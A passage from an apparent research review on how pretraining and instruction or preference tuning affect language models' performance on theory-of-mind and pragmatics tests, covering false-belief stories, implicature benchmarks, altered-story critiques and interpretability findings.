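The adult scores measure the majority's judgment rather than a typical person's performance. Each of the 29,259 responses was to a single statement, and Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if most of the people who judged it were right. A majority usually does better than its average member. The percentages for each order are also imprecise because they come from only 14 statements, each asked four times.

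Flan-PaLM's lead over PaLM is far too big to be noise, though, and the two models have the same size and pretraining, so fine-tuning must have caused it. Street and colleagues suggest that a model of this size has a "computational potential" for theory of mind that needs fine-tuning to be realised. This is closer to the view that tuning draws out an ability.

The scores on facts suggest a simpler explanation for most of the gain. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on mental states by 25 percentage points and accuracy on facts by 34. PaLM could not reliably confirm facts just stated in the story, so its 59% on mental states is almost no evidence about whether it could follow what the characters believed. Street and colleagues' own figures show that PaLM did equally badly on both, although they write that it did well on facts and poorly on mental states. PaLM's answers also depended on the order of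 the options. It answered "true" 73% of the time when the question ended in "true or false" and 47% when it ended in "false or true". Flan-PaLM's figures were 59% and 58%.

So fine-tuning probably taught PaLM mainly to answer true-or-false questions about a text. According to the appendix of Street and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Google fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on more than 1,800 language tasks phrased as instructions, including instructions like those in this test. The tuning may also have improved the model's grasp of mental states, but the experiment can't show this because PaLM failed the control.

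Flan-PaLM also fits the cooperative hypothesis poorly. It was fine-tuned on tasks with known answers and was not rewarded for adapting to a conversation partner. PaLM had already been exposed to dialogue, since social media conversations made up half its pretraining data. Another instruction-tuned model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, scored 52% on mental states, about the same as guessing, so instruction tuning alone does not guarantee a good score. The simplified prompt, which labelled the question and the answer, made no significant difference to any model. Street and colleagues did not try worked examples, which might have helped PaLM more.

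### Inferring what a speaker means

Pragmatics covers how people mean more than their words literally mean. If Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party and he replies that he has to work, he has declined without saying no. Linguists call this an implicature. Esther has to infer what Juan intends to understand his reply, so implicatures are a natural place to look for an effect of training on dialogue.

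Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 such exchanges. They made two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means yes" and the other "which means no", and counted a model as correct if it gave the right version the higher probability. They could not get probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they used the answers those models wrote. Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86%.

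No base model scored above 61% without worked examples. GPT-3, the largest base model in the main comparison after BLOOM, scored 58%. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models scored between 71% and 82%, and GPT-4 reached the human average when Ruis and colleagues had it reason in writing first. Training on dialogue alone didn't seem to help. BlenderBot, which was fine-tuned on conversations, scored 53%, but it has only 2.7 billion parameters, so its size may explain the result.

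The kind of instruction seemed to matter as well. Flan-T5's developers had tuned it on standard benchmarks with instructions written for whole datasets, and it scored 61%, no better than the best base model. The models that did well had trained on data in which each example came with its own instruction. Ruis and colleagues suspected that this greater variety improved the scores, but they could not isolate its effect because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained its models.

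Cohere's 52-billion-parameter models are more informative, because Cohere fine-tuned the command version from the base version.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Cohere base (% correct) | Cohere command (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 75.4 |

Tuning made little difference without examples, but the command model gained nearly 13 points with one example. One example is unlikely to teach a model what people imply, so Ruis and colleagues suspected that it only showed the model what sort of answer to give. They tested this by giving the command model examples with random yes-or-no labels, and its accuracy didn't fall.

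This is better evidence that tuning adds something than the PaLM comparison is, because both Cohere models had the same help with the format and a gap of about ten points remained. But the random-label check covered only tuned models, so it is unclear how well the examples conveyed the format to the base model. There was also no control with literal answers, which would have shown whether the command model was simply better at judging whether a sentence fits a conversation.

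In 2022, Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced an understanding of implicature. They extrapolated linearly from GPT-3's scores and estimated that a base model of its kind would need 642 billion parameters to match people. Newer base models have done much better with far fewer parameters. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), Yu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the test without worked examples, and the OLMo 2 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 71.7% and 75.5%. Qwen 3's base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%, above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

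Those scores are as good as those of OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models in the same setting, so a model doesn't need post-training to reach that level. It may still need instruction data, because the OLMo 2 developers mixed some into mid-training. The exchanges have also been public since 2020, so the newer models may have seen some of them.

### Pragmatic explanations at each stage of training

Yu and colleagues' main experiment separated SFT from preference training. They used 22 models, including base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The Allen Institute for AI had done the post-training for all the models that had versions from several training stages.

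Each model had to explain a choice of words rather than answer a yes-or-no question. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could reply that they've been slacking lately and need to catch up, or could say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes. The model has to describe the intention behind one of them and say why or when a speaker might prefer it to the other.

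GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, using scenarios from two earlier datasets. Three of the researchers, who had studied pragmatics as undergraduates, reviewed 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. They used each item twice, once for each reply. GPT-4.1 judged the models' explanations against the reference explanations, first by scoring each from 1 to 10 and then by choosing the better of two.

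Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10, and DPO models generally scored 8 or more. The table shows the percentage of direct comparisons that the later-stage version won.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68 | 55 | 80 |
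| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 90 | 89 |

DPO models beat the base and SFT models in every family. SFT usually helped, but the largest OLMo 2 base model beat its SFT version, and SFT helped the larger Llama model less than the smaller one. Perhaps a strong base model has less to gain from imitating sample responses. The judge usually attributed a win to a better grasp of the speaker's goal, and it cited sensitivity to roles, relationships and politeness more often for DPO models.

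This fits the cooperative hypothesis better than anything in the PaLM comparison, because preference training rewards what people like in a response. But a DPO model could also win by explaining the same understanding more fully. Writing a clear paragraph about someone's motives is typical assistant work, and both the judge and the model that wrote the reference explanations were assistants.

To guard against this, Yu and colleagues gave every version of a model the same prompt, a template designed to get assistant-like answers from base models, and told the judge to ignore format. They also left nonsensical answers out of the average scores, which can only have helped the base models. Two trained annotators rated 150 explanations and 150 pairs. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.65 to 0.85, and they agreed reasonably well with its choices. This makes it less likely that the results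 reflect a quirk of GPT-4.1, but human raters may also prefer a fuller explanation.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate understanding from presentation. A painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother might reply either "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" or "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The OLMo 2 7B base model wrote that the second reply didn't necessarily offer to move the ladder, which is plainly wrong. The SFT model avoided that mistake, but only because it didn't interpret the second reply.

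The implicature test would have avoided this problem, because it compares probabilities and requires no writing. But Yu and colleagues report its results only for base models. Scores for the SFT and DPO versions would have helped show whether tuning improved the inference itself or mainly the model's explanation of it.

### What would show that tuning adds an ability

Tuning adds an ability only if the base model lacks it, and a low score under one prompt doesn't show that it does. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that on second-order false-belief questions with two possible answers, the Qwen2.5 7B base model was right 9% of the time and the instruct version 94%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the base model was consistently giving the object's true colour instead of the colour that one character thought another believed it to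 be. With a more structured prompt, base models of 7 and 14 billion parameters could answer almost perfectly, so the 85-point difference does not show that tuning created the ability.

A persuasive case would therefore need a base model that fails under every reasonable format, including sentence completion and worked examples, and whose log-odds are unaffected by what the character saw. The tuned version would need to pass both the false-belief stories and the true-belief controls. Even this would not be conclusive, because somebody might later find a prompt that works on the base model. But a prompt can also supply part of the reasoning, in which case the base model's success is weak evidence of what it could do alone.

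The improvement should also be larger on questions about beliefs than on questions about facts. If tuning raises both scores equally, the model has probably become better at reading or at answering questions. The PaLM comparison measured both, and the gain was larger on facts. Van Duijn and colleagues included memory questions in one of their three tests, but they had no large matched pair of base and tuned models to compare on them.

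An even better experiment would vary what the tuning teaches. A developer could fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same number of examples in the same chat format. One copy would get mathematics and code that mention no people, and the other would get conversations in which a good response depends on what the other person knows. If both copies improved equally on false-belief stories, they would probably have learned the format. If only the second improved, the conversations would have taught it something more specific, although they might still have strengthened an ability that the base model already had weakly. These groups all instead compared models that developers had tuned for general use, on mixtures of data that differ in many ways at once.

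## The view that the scores do not measure mind-reading

Sceptics question the assumption, shared by both views so far, that a high score on a belief test reflects some grasp of other minds. A model that has learned the usual plot of a false-belief story can name the right place without working out what anyone believes. If that is where the scores come from, asking which stage of training produced the model's theory of mind assumes that it has one, which nobody has shown.

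### Small changes to familiar stories

The best-known case for this view is *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), a reply to Kosinski's first results. Ullman took stories that GPT-3.5 had got right and changed a detail in each. One was Kosinski's story of Sam, who sees only the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. In the original version, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

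Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic and its contents were visible. Sam still reads the label, but she can now see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

The model did better when the prompt ended with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", giving "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had originally reported that it failed this version too. He later attributed the discrepancy to an extra space between two sentences of his prompt, which put "chocolate" ahead. If GPT-3.5 had a stable estimate of what Sam believed, an extra space shouldn't have changed it.

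In other versions of the story, GPT-3.5 still gave at least 87% probability to Sam believing the bag held chocolate. It did so when she couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself.

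Ullman chose these examples because GPT-3.5 got them wrong, so they don't show how often it makes mistakes. He argues that this doesn't matter much. Suppose a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and fails completely on 213 × 261. Averaging the results and reporting 99% success at multiplication would be misleading, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

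Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested such changes more systematically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked up hints from its owner.) They ran 15 models on six kinds of social reasoning test, and no model did well on all six. On stories about social blunders, the best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. They also wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, along the lines Ullman had suggested, and gave them to OpenAI's models as multiple-choice questions.

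GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the belief questions about the original stories, in which an object is moved. It answered none correctly when the containers were transparent or when the object was on a container instead of in it. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two variations, respectively.

A growing bias towards the original location would explain only part of this pattern. The right answer was also the new location when somebody told the character about the move, and GPT-4 scored 83.3% in that case, so it could adjust for what a character had heard even though it failed to adjust for what a character could see.

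Shapira and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have contributed to the errors. A model trained to be helpful might treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the character can't read. If so, tuning would lower scores on the altered stories while raising them on the familiar ones. This comparison can't test the idea because all the OpenAI models in it were tuned.

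### How later models handle the changes

Those results are now history. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and later ones handle most of the same changes.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, because newer models might have been trained on his stories. They tested four models that reason in writing before they answer (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini) and Claude with reasoning turned off. On five of the changes, including the transparent bag, the reasoning models got 91% of the marks on average, and Claude without reasoning got 70%. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues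 think that reasoning training made the models more reliable at finding the right answer but did not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

The other two changes were the ones GPT-4 had failed. When the containers in the moved-object story were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got none. No model got any marks when "in" became "on". In the "on" version, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its written reasoning, Claude identified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

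That looks like the template-matching sceptics suspect, although the question is less clear-cut than the one about the bag. A person coming home might well go to the chest before noticing the flower elsewhere. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals, though still significantly better than the models.

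Some of the errors may not be about belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, made small changes to the transparent-container story to find where models went wrong. Models often missed that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that stating this outright removes many of the errors. A model that answers correctly once it is told what Sam can see may have tracked her belief correctly but failed to infer that she could see through the container.

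The newest models are even more reliable, at least on easy general questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 simple prompts, mostly about images, counting and logic, in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts, but they got all sixteen attempts at a group right (four at each variant) only about 86% of the time. The test includes only prompts that some earlier model had failed, and people got 91% of the original prompts right, so an occasional failure on a trivially changed prompt is weak evidence that a current model lacks an ability. A failure that recurs every time, such as the flower on the suitcase in 2025's models, is much better evidence.

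### Matching people's answers or matching how they reach them

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman thinks one can reject both conclusions, because a test can be good evidence of theory of mind in children but poor evidence of it in a language model. Similarly, it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not to ignore a recording of the same words. We interpret a child's answer using other things we know about children, who have had far less language to learn from than a model has.

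Ullman developed this view with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa. They point out that asking whether a model has theory of mind could mean asking whether it gives the same answers as people about what others believe and want, or whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. A multiplication table and a child who can do long multiplication may agree on every problem anyone has tried, but only the child has a method for solving new ones. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about models comes from confusing the two questions. Optimists mostly cite matching answers, while sceptics mostly cite results on altered stories as evidence that the computation is different.

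Hu and colleagues care more about the computation, and they warn that scores can be too high or too low. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. The verb "thinks" can be a similar cue. Developers may also train a model on the examples it failed, which removes those failures without changing how the model works. Scores can be too low because a harder story tests more than belief. One of Shapira and colleagues' items about a mislabelled hard drive includes the word "confusingly", which may lead a reader to expect somebody to be confused, even though the character's boss has told her to ignore the label.

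It isn't obvious that the computation should always take priority. Psychologists disagree about whether people attribute beliefs by applying something like a theory, by simulating the other person, or by reading mental states more directly from visible features. Until researchers know which method people use, they can't check whether a model uses it too. They can still test whether the model's method generalises, and altered stories are a reasonable way to start.

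### Predicting a person and responding to the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only whether a model can predict what somebody will do, which the paper calls literal theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues want to know whether the model acts sensibly given what the other person does, which they call functional theory of mind. The two usually go together in people, so psychologists can test one and infer the other, but the paper argues that researchers can't assume this about a language model.

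Their simplest demonstration is rock, paper, scissors against a partner who plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, which is how many fewer points per round a player averaged than the best possible play would have earned. A player who always wins has a regret of 0, and one who picks moves at random has a regret of about 1.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted (%) | Regret per round |
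|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 96.8 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7 | 0.074 |

The Llama 2 base model predicted its partner's moves well but played almost as if it had not. Had it chosen the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". The distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned from a reasoning model's output, played almost perfectly but predicted badly. Its skill was also narrow, since its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner who responded to its moves.

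The example is a strong objection to inferring behaviour from predictions, but it is weaker evidence about minds than the terminology suggests. A model can predict "rock" after fifty rocks just by continuing the pattern. When Riemer and colleagues put the partner's actual next move in the prompt, leaving nothing to predict, Llama 3 70B Instruct still had a regret of 0.238. Some of the gap between predictions and behaviour must therefore come from trouble using information in a long prompt.

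At all three sizes of Llama 2, the base model predicted the partner more accurately than the chat version, but the chat version had lower regret. The differences in regret are within the margin of error, so they are only weak evidence that tuning lowers regret. Still, if tuning can improve one measure while worsening the other, whether it improves theory of mind depends on which measure is used.

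### A mechanism that also tracks photographs

Answering Hu and colleagues' question about computation requires looking inside a model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a tuned model. They studied its 1,920 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

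Their method compares two stories that have the same answer but differ in whether a character's belief is out of date. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. If Alice wants to find it, she will go to Elm Avenue, because she doesn't know it has moved. In the second, Alice watches Bob move the truck from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she will also go to Elm Avenue.

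Sahin and colleagues ran the model on the second story, saved the output of one head at the last token, and substituted it for that head's output on the first story. If the head carries only the answer, the swap should make no difference, because the answer is "Elm Avenue" both times. But if the head carries whether Alice's belief is out of date, the model should treat the belief as current and shift towards "Juniper Lane". They measured the size of that shift for every head. They then repeated the test with pairs of stories in which the answer changed but the status of the belief did not.

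Two largely separate groups of heads emerged. Heads in layers 29 to 35 (of 48) mattered most for whether the belief was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 mattered most for retrieving the answer. When both changed at once, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma 2 27B, another tuned model, showed the same division.

The researchers then tested versions of the task that involve no minds. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is which street the photograph shows. Another is a few lines of Python that either copy a list, so that the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or give the same list a second name, so that both change together. Much the same attention heads affected the model's answers in each version. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs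 correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with that for code.

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the heads carry the same signal across tasks by moving it from one task to another, since a correlation alone doesn't establish this. They took the average difference in the heads' output between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than adding the equivalent difference from the belief stories. The transfer was weaker in other directions. For instance, the belief signal had only 36% as much effect on the code task as the code task's own signal.

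This finding counts against the simplest sceptical account, that the model merely memorised how Sally-Anne stories go, because it is hard to see why memorisation would lead the same heads to track a Python list. It also counts against the expectation that the model would have a dedicated module for minds. Brain-imaging studies have generally found a region in people that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, but Sahin and colleagues found no counterpart to it in the model.

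Finding a shared mechanism doesn't rule out others that are specific to beliefs. The method measures only what heads contribute at the last token, and by then earlier computation has already determined that Alice's belief is out of date. The reasons for being out of date differ between tasks. A photograph is outdated because of when it was taken, whereas Alice's belief is outdated because she couldn't see the truck and nobody told her about the move. Working that out could involve knowledge about people that the photograph and list tasks don't require. The stories also came from only three templates, which leaves some room for shortcuts.

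### What remains of the question

Even if nothing in the model is specific to minds, one can argue that a general mechanism that reliably tracks what people believe still models people for practical purposes. Riemer and colleagues criticize the benchmarks but make a similar point about prediction. They say that if a system can make the predictions, whether it contains an explicit theory of mind makes no practical difference. A system that can track what people have failed to notice is a concern for anyone who wants AI that can't manipulate people, even if the same attention heads also do other things.

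A general mechanism might even be harder to avoid. If code can exercise the heads that track outdated beliefs, removing people from the training text might not stop those heads from forming. But the system would still have to learn what people can see, what they want and what they do about it, so leaving out human text could remove a lot. Sahin and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results can't show how much.

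The reply depends on the word "reliably", and sceptics now question whether the models are reliable. High scores on familiar stories don't establish that. Shapira and colleagues also argue that claims about the emergence of theory of mind are unfalsifiable without access to the training data, because the developer may have trained on the tests or on descriptions of them. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included part of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests. With open models, researchers can at least search the data.

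Researchers can also ask at what stage a model's answers start to depend on what a character saw or heard, and whether that dependence holds when the story changes. This question is narrower than where theory of mind comes from, and answering it doesn't require deciding whether the model reasons as people do. Hu and colleagues, despite their doubts, propose experiments on whether the ability can appear in pretraining or needs tuning. It is also unclear when the heads that track outdated beliefs formed in the models Sahin and colleagues studied. Both models were tuned, so the heads could have formed in pretraining, and post-training may have sharpened them or left them unchanged.

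## Base and tuned models compared on the same false-belief stories

In early 2026, two groups ran base and tuned versions of many open models on the 192 passages. Trott, Taylor and colleagues found that a model's size predicted its accuracy but tuning did not, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that tuning helped. Both groups used log-odds and gave base and tuned models the same text, so differences in prompting can't explain the conflict. Much of it is due to the word "thinks", which ends half of the passages and affects models' answers whether or not the character is mistaken.

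### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 20 base and 21 tuned models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia. They left out closed commercial models, which might have scored higher, because developers rarely disclose enough about those models' size, data and tuning to separate the effects.

For each model, the researchers tested whether the log-odds depended on what the character knew. After correcting for the 41 tests, they found a significant effect in 14 models (34%), always in the right direction. This count is cautious because a modest effect can easily miss the threshold with only 12 plots. When they analysed all 41 models together, the effect of the character's knowledge was clear.

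The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best was 74.5%, equal to GPT-3's score from 2022 but well below the human 82.7%. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B both reached the top level among the models. These two versions are known to share their pretraining, which is not certain for davinci and text-davinci-002, and tuning made almost no difference to their overall accuracy.

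To look for a general effect of tuning, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, the number of tokens in its training and whether it was tuned. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher. Neither of the other two factors had a significant effect. (Size seems to have mattered in 2022 as well. The worst of the GPT-3 models that Trott and colleagues tested then was the smallest one, and it was a tuned model.)

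Simply comparing averages would make the effect of tuning look larger than the regression does. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, so the 20 base models must have averaged about 53%. But all the Pythia models are base models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, and Rivière and colleagues found that the ones they tested scored at chance whatever their size. Including models like these lowers the base average for reasons unrelated to tuning, so the regression is the better comparison.

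Still, an effect that isn't significant may not be zero. With 41 averages and large differences between families, the regression could easily miss a gain of a few points. It also treated every model as a separate case instead of subtracting each base model's score from that of its own tuned version. Subtracting would have cancelled out whatever the pair had in common, making a small effect easier to detect.

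Results were similar for seven larger models: the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, plus the tuned Qwen 2.5 72B. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew. Tuned models had both the highest score (73.4%, Llama 3 70B Instruct) and the lowest (57.8%, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct). None of the seven scored higher than the much smaller OLMo 2 13B.

Tuning didn't make the 41 models' answers significantly more like people's, either. The researchers measured how much of the passage-to-passage variation in people's answers each model's log-odds explained. The highest figure was 26%, from a tuned version of OLMo 2 13B, but again only model size was a significant predictor.

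These results all come from sentence completion. When the researchers asked the tuned models questions instead, average accuracy rose by only 2.6 points. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the regression may slightly understate the benefit of tuning. One possible source of error remained, because the researchers began each model's reply to an explicit passage with "David thinks the wine is in the".

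### How "thinks" changes the answer

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters from six families: OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, K2-V2 and Llama 3.1 and 3.2. They analysed individual answers and estimated separate effects for false-belief and true-belief stories and for explicit and implicit cues.

On false-belief stories, models did better when the passage ended with "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it ended with "David goes to get the wine from the". On true-belief stories, the models did worse with "thinks" than with "goes". The researchers call this pattern a crossover. "Thinks" makes models more likely to answer with the original location, which is right when David did not see the wine being moved and wrong when he did.

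This can greatly distort a score. In an extreme case, a model's answers would not depend on what David saw at all. It would always give the original location after "thinks" and the current location after "goes".

| Passage | Right answer | Imaginary model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | Garage | Garage | 100% |
| False belief, "goes" | Garage | Fridge | 0% |
| True belief, "thinks" | Fridge | Garage | 0% |
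| True belief, "goes" | Fridge | Fridge | 100% |

A model that responded only to the verb could average 50%, the same as guessing, and still get a perfect score if tested only on false-belief stories ending in "thinks". Real models also respond to the story, so the pattern is less extreme.

Rivière and colleagues regard false-belief stories with an implicit cue as the best test of whether a model is reasoning about minds. In these stories, a model gets no help from the verb and can't succeed by naming the object's real location. But it could succeed by always naming the original location, so true-belief stories ending in "thinks" are also needed. A model that does well on both must be using something other than these shortcuts.

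In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, larger models did much better than smaller ones on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. Adults also find the true-belief versions somewhat harder, but by a much smaller margin. Trott, Taylor and colleagues found that the effect of the verb itself grew with model size, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the implicit cue lowered models' performance by about the same amount at every size.

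The verb can even lead a model to favour an answer that contradicts the story. When Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence to be about Marta, who had moved the wine herself, OLMo 2 13B still favoured the garage after "Marta thinks".

### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Linguists call "know" a factive verb because a speaker who uses it takes for granted that what follows is true. "David knows the wine is in the fridge" makes sense only if the wine is there. "Think" and "believe" are non-factive, so "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" can be true whether or not the wine is there.

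A non-factive verb such as "believes" often suggests that what follows is false. Rouillard and Schwarz (2018), in *Presuppositional implicatures*, discuss a principle that explains why. If two sentences differ only in that one takes an extra fact for granted, and it would be appropriate to do so, the speaker should use the one that does. "Mary believes that 2+2=4" sounds odd because everybody accepts that 2+2=4, so the speaker should have said "knows".

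Listeners can draw inferences from a speaker's choice of "believes" over "knows". Somebody who says "John believes that I have a sister" seems to be saying that she has no sister, because she would know if she had one and would then have said "knows". "John believes that Mary has a sister" doesn't suggest much about whether Mary has one, because the speaker may not know. Rouillard and Schwarz argue that the strength of the inference depends on whether the speaker is a reliable source on the matter.

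A story's narrator is a highly reliable source, and this one has just said that the wine is in the fridge. If David were right, the natural sentence would be "David knows the wine is in the fridge." The next word after "David thinks the wine is in the" is therefore likely to be "garage", the only other place the story has offered.

This is a reasonable inference about how people write, and pretraining rewards a model for making it. In true-belief stories, though, the inference conflicts with the events, since David watched Marta put the wine in the fridge. A careful reader would give more weight to the events than to the verb, but many models don't.

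Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried only "thinks" and "goes", and they recommend testing other verbs such as "believe" and "assume". "Knows" would be especially informative because, if the explanation is right, models should lean towards the current location after it, even though it names a mental state just as "thinks" does. If they still leaned towards the original location, the cause would more likely be a general association between mental-state verbs and stories about mistakes. Their own explanation combines the two ideas, since it allows that models may also have learned the usual outcome of stories like Sally-Anne. They showed that the difference between the two cues has a causal effect by adding and subtracting it inside a tuned OLMo 2 model, but this doesn't show what the model learned it from.

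Other work suggests that general conclusions shouldn't rest on a single verb. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether models could confirm that a user held a belief the user had just expressed. The test used 500 true claims and 500 false ones, with 18 expressions such as "I believe", "I am certain" and "I was told". With one expression, average accuracy across ten models was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, while with another it was 14 points lower. The task concerns the user's beliefs rather than a character's, but changing the verb again reversed a result.

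### People have the same bias

Trott, Taylor and colleagues used the models' behaviour to make a prediction about people. If models learn from text that "thinks" suggests a mistaken belief, people who have learned the same language might respond to the word the same way. Existing data could test this, because the 2022 study had also varied the verb for its human participants.

The prediction was right. Other things being equal, the odds of a participant choosing the original location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after the implicit cue (a coefficient of −1.02, since e^1.02 ≈ 2.8). The researchers fitted the same kind of regression to each model's answers, and the median coefficient was −1.08. The human coefficient was at the 49th percentile of the models.

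What the character knew had a larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. The verb affected people about as much as it affected a typical model, but people responded much more strongly to whether David saw the wine move, which is why they made fewer mistakes overall.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could fully explain the human verb effect, but not all of people's sensitivity to knowledge. They suggest that the verb effect is easier to learn because it is largely a convention about one word, whereas tracking knowledge requires a representation of the scene and of who knows what. But the verb effect also takes some understanding of the story. The word "thinks" does not by itself make a garage more likely than a fridge, so a model needs some record of where the wine really is for the word to shift its answer towards the other place.

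Attentive adults also show this bias, so it is weak evidence that models lack theory of mind. But it is a good reason not to rely on scores from passages that end in "thinks".

Children may show a related effect. In *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested 88 German children aged three to six. Younger children tended to pass true-belief tasks and fail false-belief ones, and older ones tended to do the opposite. The researchers think the true-belief question confuses older children. People don't usually ask what somebody thinks or will do unless a mistake is possible, so a child who sees no mistake may assume there is a hidden one.

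They compared this with a task in which a coloured sign at a crossing showed where a vehicle had gone. Asking what a correct sign says is as trivial as asking about a correct belief, but it gives children no reason to think anybody might be mistaken. In this task, 93% of the children answered correctly.

The children resemble the models only in part. The children had trouble with the question "Where will she go now?", which is about an action and doesn't contain "think", whereas models do relatively well on true-belief passages that end with an action. The hint for the models is mostly the verb, but the children may have taken a hint from being asked at all.

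Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, describe a rival explanation in which four-year-olds don't yet represent beliefs. Instead, they use the rule that somebody who has perceptual access to a thing knows about it and acts successfully, and anybody else acts unsuccessfully. A child might apply the rule to a character who has been out of the room and expect the character to go to the wrong place, even though the character saw the move. This can't be the main explanation for the models, because David goes out in both versions of the wine story, and a model using the rule would therefore fail the true-belief version with either verb.

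### What tuning changed

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.57. For reasoning versions, the increase over the base models was 0.74, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.39.

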